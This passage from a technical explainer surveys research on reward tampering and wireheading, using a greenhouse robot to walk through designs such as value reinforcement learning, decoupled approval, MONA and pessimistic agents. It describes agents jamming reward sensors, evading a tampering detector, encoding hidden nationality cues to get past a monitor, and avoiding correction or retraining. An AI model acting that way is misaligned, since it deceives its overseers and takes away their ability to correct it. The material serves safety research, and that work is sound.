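- to achieve what the gardener means by healthy plants, which is probably green leaves and moist soil

With the first goal, the robot can succeed by rewriting the list. The second goal prevents that, but it also makes the robot defend its description against a gardener who says the plants need drier soil. With the third, the robot treats the description as a hypothesis and the gardener's comment as evidence about it.

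In Yudkowsky's example, the robot is 90% sure that the gardener would approve of some action. If she approves, she has an 80% chance of saying so and a 0.01% chance of objecting by mistake. If she doesn't approve, she has a 90% chance of objecting and a 1% chance of approving by mistake. By Bayes' rule, her "yes" raises the robot's confidence from 90% to 99.86%, and her "no" lowers it to 0.1%. Even her silence raises it to about 95%, because she is more likely to speak up when she disapproves.

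The numbers have to be real estimates of something outside the robot. Yudkowsky warns that if certain events simply raise or lower each goal's weight, the goals will become proxies for those events, whatever the programmers call the weights. A robot like that might try to make the gardener say "yes", or type it in for her.

### From rewards to utility functions

Yudkowsky's proposal was a design sketch, and mathematical versions followed about ten years later. Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The history includes how the readings came about, so a moist reading need not count if the robot had just put the probe in a cup.

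Everitt and colleagues point out that if a fixed way of acting reliably gets the job done, some function of this kind will always work, because it can reward the agent for acting that way and for nothing else. But a designer who could write down such a function could program the behaviour directly.

Dewey also described an agent that doesn't know its utility function. It scores each possible future using a pool of candidate functions, weighting each candidate by how likely it would be given the evidence in that future. This lets the agent learn what people want, but it also lets the agent cheat by arranging for evidence in favour of a candidate that is easy to satisfy.

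In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard describes an agent that learns a model of its environment from what it has done and seen, then applies its utility function to the states of that model. He got the idea from thinking about his dogs, which were out of sight. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs as his mental model represented them, so he had a reason to avoid any delusion that would make the model wrong.

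### Why Hibbard's agent declines the delusion box

In Hibbard's first example, the world has three true-or-false variables. They follow a repeating pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance of breaking the pattern at each step. The agent can see two of the variables, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also replace what it sees with any values it chooses, which gives it a delusion box.

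The hidden variable always equals the value one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. An agent that uses the box has to work from old observations. The 1% errors accumulate until it is only guessing, and its score falls towards 0.5. Fake observations can't make up for this, because the score depends on the hidden variable in the agent's model, not on what the agent sees.

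A second example shows that the variable doesn't have to be hidden. The agent tries to predict a visible variable that stays the same for four steps and then takes a random value. When the agent can see the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, which averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 when the box is on.

The greenhouse robot would be in the same position if one of two beds dried out each night and it had enough water for only one. It could water the dry bed every morning if its probe worked, but would choose the right bed only half the time if the probe were in a cup.

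Hibbard notes that the utility must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. A robot that remembered its readings but forgot that it had fetched the cup would trust the moist readings.

He says his case is a demonstration by examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. Both examples also favour his conclusion, because the agent's score depends on keeping up with a changing world. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned how the world works would not need further observations, so using the box would not hurt it, though it still would not help.

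Hibbard proves that such an agent won't rewrite its own utility function, assuming that it discounts the future at a constant rate, changes itself only for a definite gain, and has a program that nothing in the environment can read or alter. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he uses himself as an example. He avoids methamphetamine because he predicts that it would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

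### Treating reward as evidence

Writing a utility function is hard when the goal is vague or nobody can read the agent's model, but giving a reward is easy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) therefore proposes an agent that still receives rewards but treats each one as evidence about an unknown true utility function. The agent tries to maximise that function instead of the reward.

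This isn't enough by itself. Suppose a gardener rates the robot's work, and the robot thinks there is a two-thirds chance that she wants moist soil and a one-third chance that she is growing cacti and wants it dry. Letting a bed dry out is worth −1 if she wants it moist and 1 if she wants it dry. Leaving the bed alone is worth 0 either way. The robot could let the bed dry out and jam its reward sensor at 1. It would then observe dry soil and a reward of 1, which could only mean that she wanted dry soil, so the plan appears to be worth 1. Everitt and Hutter use the same numbers in their own example, which concerns an agent that loses at chess on purpose. They prove that without a further constraint, this kind of agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

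The constraint compares two predictions of the next reward. One uses everything the robot knows about the world, including the state of its sensor. The other uses only its beliefs about what the gardener wants. The robot may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to, where B is the first prediction and C the second. If the robot dries the bed and jams the sensor, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 100%, while C gives it 33%, so the constraint forbids the plan. Drying the bed with a working sensor is allowed, but it is worth ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−1) = −⅓, so the robot leaves the bed alone.

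Everitt and Hutter's theorem says that, for the actions that remain, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The sum runs over all states s and all candidate utility functions u, and C(u) is the probability that u is the true one. The reward no longer appears, so the agent has nothing to gain by faking it. The proof works because the constraint stops an agent from expecting its own action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. For example, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't make anyone more confident that there is milk in it, although seeing the milk should. Tampering is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes, since what one sees is then no evidence of what the fridge contains.

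In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states in which the sensor worked.

The designer doesn't have to list the forbidden kinds of tampering, which is an advantage over Metoyer's penalty for each press of the reset button. But the constraint can miss some of them. If the robot thought moist and dry soil equally likely to be what the gardener wanted, a fault that swapped good rewards with bad ones would pass the test, and the robot would learn the opposite of what she meant. The theorem shows only that the robot has no incentive to cause such a fault. It also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the two predictions to match exactly whenever the sensor works. A real robot's predictions would seldom match exactly,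 so its designer would have to allow some tolerance, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the result would then hold.

### Planning with the current reward function

Designers who already have a reward function can apply Yudkowsky's principle more directly. In the notation for reward tampering, a standard agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so whatever reward function is in force at a future step t scores that step. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. At step k, the agent adds up

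R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

over the future steps, so the function in force now scores all of them. A plan to reset the moisture target then gains nothing by the reset.

The agent also has to predict what it will do after its reward function changes, which it can do in two ways. Suppose the greenhouse robot's moisture target is too low by mistake, and a technician is coming tomorrow to correct it. A robot that takes the correction into account foresees that it will soon water more than its present target calls for, so it has a reason to avoid the technician. A robot that plans as if it will always follow its present target expects the same future whether or not the technician comes, so it neither hides nor interferes. Once the technician has changed the target, it plans with the new one.

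In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the first kind of agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The second kind lets the user correct it and collects diamonds.

The second kind looks safer, but it won't protect its reward function from any update, good or faulty. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) favoured the first kind, concluding that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects and judges them by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between guarding against accidents and letting people make changes. For a robot whose target may well be wrong, letting people make changes seems more important.

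Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that learn the intended reward function directly from what the user says or does, much as in Yudkowsky's third kind of goal. Such an agent would go to the user as soon as possible to get better information. That is usually welcome, but nothing in the design limits how the agent gets the information. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might interrogate the user by force.

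### When the model or the signal becomes the target

A predicted state of the soil is still only a pattern in the robot's memory, which the robot might edit to represent moist soil. A robot that scores its plans with its present model gains nothing from this edit, because that model predicts that the soil will still be dry afterwards. But if the program rewards the robot at each step for what it believes at that step, the edit increases its reward. Designers could easily build this second kind of robot by accident when they meant to build the first.

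Retraining the model can cause trouble even if the robot never tampers with it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that stores 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version that stores the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the first number used to stand for "moist" but now stands for "dry", and the reward function still treats it as "moist", the robot will start drying out the soil. A robot that foresaw this might resist retraining. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores future changes to its model has no reason to influence them. The reward function must still interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, however.

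Hibbard accepts that the model may also be wrong, but argues that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot while drying their hair. This is true of large errors, but small ones can matter more than he suggests because a planner tends to exploit them, as Byrnes warned about LeCun's critic.

Everitt and Hutter also found a gap in the central idea. The robot's reward signal is part of the world, so a utility function over states of the world can score the signal. "The memory chip holds a 1" is a fact about the greenhouse, just as "the soil is moist" is. They define a utility function that scores the signal, and an agent with that function gets the most utility by jamming its sensor.

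Their answer is to use only utility functions that ignore the state of the sensor. If tampering can still change a state's utility by a small amount, the agent can gain at most that amount from tampering. One way to keep the amount small is to add up utility over many parts of the world. In a greenhouse with a hundred beds that all count equally, faking one bed would raise the total by no more than 1%.

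An agent that has to learn its utility function may have trouble ruling out bad candidates. For example, the hypothesis that the gardener wants the signal to be high fits every reward the robot will ever receive, whether or not anyone has tampered with the reward. No reward can count against this hypothesis, so the designer has to give it a low prior probability.

### When the model changes its categories

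Even a well-chosen goal can lose its meaning when the agent improves its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer score anything. AIXI avoids the problem because its goal concerns only its reward channel, which stays the same. De Blanc rejects that solution because a reward is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world.

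He proposes translating the goal. The agent looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a set of probabilities over several old states. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states it maps to. A good map lets the agent use either model in place of the other. If the agent translates a state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar observations.

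De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, and then discovers that there are five. A simple search found a map that matched the old left end to the new left end and the old right end to the new right end, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

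The method needs small models with the same actions and observations, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc. A deeper difficulty is that it preserves how the old variable behaved, which may not be what the designer cared about. Suppose the greenhouse robot's first model had a single variable for soil moisture, learned from a probe near the surface, and a better model has separate variables for moisture at the surface and at the roots. The map would probably choose the surface variable because it behaves most like the old one, even though the plants take up water through their roots.

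### Finding the right variable

Hibbard expected designers to describe what they cared about in words, pictures or numbers, and the agent to search its learned model for a match. "John Smith is healthy" would require it to find both John Smith and his health. He admitted that a description might match nothing, or several things. *The Pointers Problem* treats this matching problem as the main conceptual obstacle to aligning AI. People want their friends to be happy, not just to seem happy, yet "happiness" is a variable in each person's model of the world. Anyone who wants a machine to pursue happiness has to say what that variable points to.

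Observations alone may not be enough for an agent to learn a model of the world rather than of its sensors. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) starts from the fact that different sets of hidden variables can explain the same data equally well. As long as the greenhouse probe works, a model that tracks soil moisture and one that tracks only the probe's readings will predict the same readings. The paper finds that a preference for simple explanations can help, together with suitable training tasks and network design. Useful training data for the greenhouse would include days when the probe was out of the soil and a camera could see the plants.

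A model can also contain the right information but mix it across variables. *DSReg* (2026) discusses LeJEPA, a method for training world models. Under certain assumptions, LeJEPA can recover the true variables, but only as mixtures of one another. The greenhouse robot might learn one variable equal to soil moisture plus battery charge and another equal to moisture minus charge. Together they contain both quantities, but neither is moisture alone. If an engineer saw the first variable rise whenever the robot watered, and so made that variable the goal, the robot could raise it by recharging instead. *DSReg* offers a way to separate the mixture into individual variables, leaving only their order and signs unknown. The engineer would still have to work out which one was moisture, and whether a high value meant wet or dry.

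*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept in one agent's model is sure to have a counterpart in another's. The two agents make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain them with different hidden variables. A variable in one model will translate into the other if separate observations each reveal it and it accounts for everything those observations have in common. Soil moisture might qualify, because the probe reading and the droop of the leaves each reveal it, and once the moisture is known, neither helps much in predicting the other. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee. The guarantee is less useful if the robot predicts the greenhouse much better than the gardener can, because it assumes that their predictions agree.

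The gardener's own mistakes complicate the translation further. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests using a capable AI model to represent what a person believed when they gave feedback. It assumes that a linear map can turn the AI's concepts into the person's, and cites substantial evidence that networks represent many human concepts linearly. The represented beliefs should also leave out whatever the person would miss. If the gardener praises the robot because the surface looks dark and wet, her praise is evidence that she wants moist soil, but not that the soil around the roots was moist. If that soil was dry, a system that assumed she could see it would wrongly conclude that she was happy with dry roots.

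## Limiting the pull of a satisfaction signal

Designers often can't find what represents "healthy plants" in a robot's world model, so many will keep training robots with a number that the robot measures or a person types in. They can still reduce how much the robot gains by taking control of that number, or make training less likely to lead it to try.

### Needs that can be full

The simplest change is to stop rewarding the robot for more of a good thing once it reaches the set point, or to penalize it for any excess. Pihlakas (2024) argues that this makes agents safer in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, a set of benchmarks begun with Joel Pyykkö. An agent close to its targets has little left to gain, so it has less reason to do anything extreme. An agent with several needs must also balance them, because plenty of food does not make up for a lack of water.

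A ceiling on the score does reduce the incentive to tamper with it. For the robot whose owners scrap it if they catch it cheating, a 2% risk per step was enough to deter it because cheating could earn at most 1 per step. If the score had no ceiling and the robot could set it to 100, the robot would cheat even if it were certain to be caught, because a single step of cheating would earn more than the 8.5 that honest work earns in total.

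Balancing the needs is less effective against tampering. Suppose satisfaction is the lower of the two scores instead of their average, so a full battery can no longer make up for dry soil. The robot's satisfaction starts at 0.4. Watering the soil thoroughly raises it to 0.7, wetting only the probe raises it to 0.8, and overwriting the score raises it to 1, so both shortcuts still score higher than doing the job. With ten needs, the robot would have to falsify the reading of every sensor that showed a problem, but it could still overwrite the overall score in one step.

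Pihlakas built eight main test environments on small grids to see whether agents can learn goals of this kind. In some of them, an agent loses points when its level of food or drink is too low or too high. The learning agents trained for about a million steps, and each test episode lasted 400 steps. These are average scores on layouts that changed from one episode to the next, with the best of three network designs for PPO and for DQN, another standard learning algorithm:

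| Agent | Eat as much as possible | Keep food in range | Keep food and drink in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

The hand-written rules show that the tasks are easy, yet agents that had learned to eat did no better than chance at keeping their food in range. It is unclear from the averages whether they ate too much or too little. Pihlakas tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, only once per task, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. Metoyer's agents learned well from homeostatic rewards when they could not reset their needs, so the agents that did no better than chance may have failed because of how they were trained, not because of homeostasis itself. Still, a designer cannot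 assume that an agent will learn moderation just because the score rewards it.

Pihlakas says that specification gaming should not be possible in these environments because the scoring combines several objectives and is concave, so further gains on any one objective count for less and less. But none of the environments lets an agent change its own readings, so the results don't apply to tampering. Metoyer's results do apply, and they show that a ceiling on the reward did not stop the reset button from ruining the agents' learning.

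### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) changed which action the signal reinforces but not the signal's size. Their agents learn from the approval of a supervisor, who rates an action with its long-term consequences in mind. The agent therefore only has to pick the action that would get the highest rating now.

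Normally the rating is for the action the agent has just taken. If that action interferes with the rating, the agent never gets an honest opinion of it. Decoupled approval avoids this as follows:

1. The agent observes its situation.
2. It draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other.
3. It carries out the first.
4. The supervisor rates the second, although the first may have corrupted the rating by the time it arrives.
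5. The learning algorithm makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

Suppose the greenhouse robot can water the beds, which the gardener rates 1, or press a button that adds 10 to any rating that arrives, which she rates 0. At first it does each half the time. In ordinary training, pressing brings a rating of 10 and watering brings 1, so the robot learns to press. With decoupled approval, the robot is pressing the button during half of its questions about either action. The ratings it receives for watering are therefore 1 or 11, an average of 6, and those for pressing are 0 or 10, an average of 5. Watering still averages 1 more than pressing, so the robot learns to water.

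The proof generalises this. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ the honest rating and c the corruption. The average update is

E[(δ + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The corruption becomes a separate factor because the agent chose its two actions independently. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so no update can raise them all. On average, the agent therefore learns as if nobody had tampered with the ratings.

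This requires the corruption to add the same amount whatever the question, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. If the button replaced every rating with 10, the averages would be 5.5 for watering and 5 for pressing, so watering would keep half its lead. If pressing the button instead played the gardener a recording in praise of it, only the ratings of pressing would rise, to an average of 5. Watering would stay at 1, so the robot would learn to press.

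They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment that Ramana Kumar and other DeepMind researchers built for studying tampering. REALab stores each rating or reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then unlocks a door to a large one worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the value the agent read was ever more than 10 away from the true one.

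| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is probably about how often an agent knocks them by accident. Most of the improvement came from approval without long-range planning. These agents moved the blocks when they came across them but did not go looking for them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining block-moving.

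The tampering detector fired in 98% of episodes when the researchers tested it on an agent it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to shift both blocks a little at a time and evaded it in 46% of episodes. Metoyer's penalty on the reset worked because a program could count every press, whereas here the agent could game the count.

The test provides limited evidence about real supervision. A network that had learned from the true rewards gave the approval, rather than a person, and the agents needed about 100 million steps. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions that the robot never carried out, which is harder than judging what it did.

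### Short horizons and borrowed foresight

Google DeepMind researchers later applied the short-horizon half of this idea to language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to stop agents from learning multi-step tricks, including ones that no supervisor would notice.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. If the greenhouse robot carries a cup of water to the probe in the morning and reads a high score all afternoon, training reinforces the trip. Under MONA, training adjusts each action only by

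r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing how things turned out. The gardener therefore doesn't have to recognise the trip with the cup as tampering. If she sees no use in it, it earns nothing.

The first test used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to write test cases for a programming problem and then code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code.

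In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, two applicants both earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but the model described the Welsh one as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and the English one as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, the swap made no difference, and the model scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

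The third test, Camera Dropbox, most resembles gaming a satisfaction score because the agent can interfere with a sensor. The agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole on a small grid, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push both in and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera.

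The source of the forecast matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the model finish each decision and used the result as the approval. Nationality was again hidden in the summaries, because the model in training learned to write them in a tone that swayed the frozen copy. They describe this procedure as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The result shows that separating an agent from its judge is not enough when the judgement still depends on the action's consequences.

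MONA lowers an agent's performance almost by definition, since the agent gives up any plan whose value its overseer can't see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have had little reason to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still catch and patch the hacks those systems found.

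The loss in task performance can be much larger when the overseer is a learned model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed from the published data that ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time and MONA with ideal approval never did. The best run with a learned overseer also never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. A hacking rate of zero is easy to reach when the agent mostly fails at the task. These were small pilot runs, and more training might help.

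MONA does not remove the incentive for single-step tricks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the present reward and the present approval. Overwriting a score takes one step and is rewarded immediately, as Metoyer's reset was. The gardener's disapproval would have to outweigh the relief, and the robot might find ways to make her approve. The designer also has to decide what counts as a step. If "tidy the greenhouse" is a single step, the robot can fetch the cup during that step.

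### Assuming the worst about an untried plan

An agent might hold back from seizing its signal because it isn't sure what the signal is. In the argument about the card in front of the camera, uncertainty instead led the agent to run an experiment to find out. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that would probably decline to run that experiment.

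The agent holds many hypotheses about how the world works, each with a probability. It takes the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share β of its belief, and ignores the rest. It then chooses the policy π that does best in the worst case among the hypotheses ν that remain:

π = argmax_π min_ν V(π, ν)

Suppose the greenhouse robot gives a 90% probability to "my reward is the number in memory" and 10% to "my reward is how satisfied the gardener is". Overwriting the number is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and, say, 0.1 under the second. Watering is worth 0.85 under both. An ordinary agent averages over the hypotheses, gets 0.91 for overwriting and 0.85 for watering, and overwrites. With β at 0.95, the robot keeps both hypotheses and compares the worst cases, which are 0.1 for overwriting and 0.85 for watering, so it waters. With β at 0.8, it would keep only the first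 hypothesis and overwrite.

The protection therefore lasts only while the benign hypothesis stays in the set. As long as the number and the gardener's satisfaction agree, no evidence favours either hypothesis. But if she is pleased one morning and types the wrong rating, that counts against the benign hypothesis, and enough such mistakes could push it below 5%.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, perhaps a person, who can act on its behalf. The agent tends to let the mentor act when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than the agent would in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

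Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For nearly any such event, the agent's hypotheses include a world exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Nothing can refute that hypothesis until the event happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in mind and avoids the event, even if the designers never thought of it. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

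(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigned to the true world, and c is the weight of the world where reward stops, relative to the true one. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β above 0.9999999. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could raise w considerably but would not raise c.

The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent is safe only if the mentor also avoids causing the catastrophe. In the general form, nobody could compute what the agent would do. Cohen and Hutter compare the two hypotheses about reward only informally, outside the theorem, and say that the worrying half of their argument deserves more weight than the reassuring half. Although rewards in their framework never exceed 1, they think an agent might still try to take over all existing infrastructure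 to secure its rewards, which counts against relying on satiation alone.

### When one remedy undoes another

Architectures such as NARS acquire goals and concepts as they run, so protecting the signal solves only part of the problem. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes how such an agent's goals can change by accident ("drift") or on purpose ("hacking"), and the drawbacks of each remedy.

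| Change | In the greenhouse | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Filling the tank becomes rewarding in itself | Fix the goals, and never let something become a goal because it predicts reward | The goals depend on definitions that may stop fitting |
| Representation drift | The robot's idea of a plant comes to include weeds | Let many subgoals acquire value of their own | More motivation drift, and more openings for hacking |
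| Motivation hacking | The robot swaps its goals for easier ones | Predict what each action will do to the world, and judge it by present goals | Far more computation |
| Representation hacking | The robot simulates a greenhouse full of healthy plants | Do the same, with goals that no simulation can satisfy | Such goals are very hard to define |

The first two remedies conflict. People pick up new values by association, which is how money comes to seem worth having for its own sake. This tendency keeps people steady when their beliefs change, even though it looks like a flaw to remove from a machine. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who loses their faith but keeps helping the poor because helping has come to matter in itself. A machine with one fixed goal lacks this stability, so a change in how it understands that goal changes everything it does.

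One risk of association is that if healthy plants acquire value because they predict reward, a convincing simulation of them may acquire some too. Herd and colleagues also suspect that people are open to wireheading because "a new source of pleasure" has predicted reward in the past, so it appeals to them before they try it.

For deliberate hacking, they propose the same remedy as Yudkowsky, which is for the agent to judge each change by its present goals. They accept the logic but doubt that an agent would have the resources to run a full prediction for every line of thought. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent choose its thoughts by quick learned values and check only its actions against a world model.

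That compromise could fail in NARS, where doubting a belief is a mental operation. The check would skip it as a thought, yet by the published formulas it can raise satisfaction while the soil stays dry. To prevent this, a designer would have to treat any operation that alters beliefs or goals as an action. Herd and colleagues ran no experiments and do not choose between fixed and human-like goals. Their argument is most useful as a warning against testing one remedy at a time.

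### Out of reach or of little weight

Designers who keep a satisfaction mechanism can try to put it where the agent can't alter it, as LeCun does with his fixed cost module, or they can let it count for less, as a parameter in NARS does for the pull of pleasure. Suppose the greenhouse robot scores its plans by

(1 − w) × predicted state of the greenhouse + w × predicted satisfaction

where w is the weight on satisfaction. The figures are the ones from the earlier comparisons, and overwriting uses no charge.

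| Plan | w = 1 | w = 0.1 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the beds | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Overwrite the score and leave the beds dry | 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| Water the beds, then overwrite the score | 1 | 0.865 | 0.85 |

At a weight of 0.1, the robot no longer lets the plants die to raise its score. But it still overwrites the score after watering, because a planner takes any gain, however small, and overwriting brings some gain unless the weight is zero.

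A lock makes tampering harder but, unlike a lower weight on satisfaction, doesn't reduce the gain from it. It also protects only what is behind it, so the robot can still put the probe in the cup, and a clever enough robot may get round the lock. The two measures work better together. With full weight on satisfaction, tampering after watering gains 0.15 a step, which adds up to 15 if the change lasts and γ is 0.99. With a weight of 0.1, the total is 1.5, so a much weaker lock, or a much smaller risk of getting caught, is enough to deter tampering.

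That reasoning applies to planners, but a small weight is less reassuring for an agent that learns by trial and error. Each press of Metoyer's reset button earned very little, yet those small rewards may have kept the agents from learning the way to the goal.

When satisfaction has a weight of zero, it is only an indicator, and it can still be wrong. Africa and Ting's models overrated their own summaries even when the grades had no effect on the reward. But a robot with such an indicator has no reason to raise the reading, and it loses nothing when a technician recalibrates the indicator.
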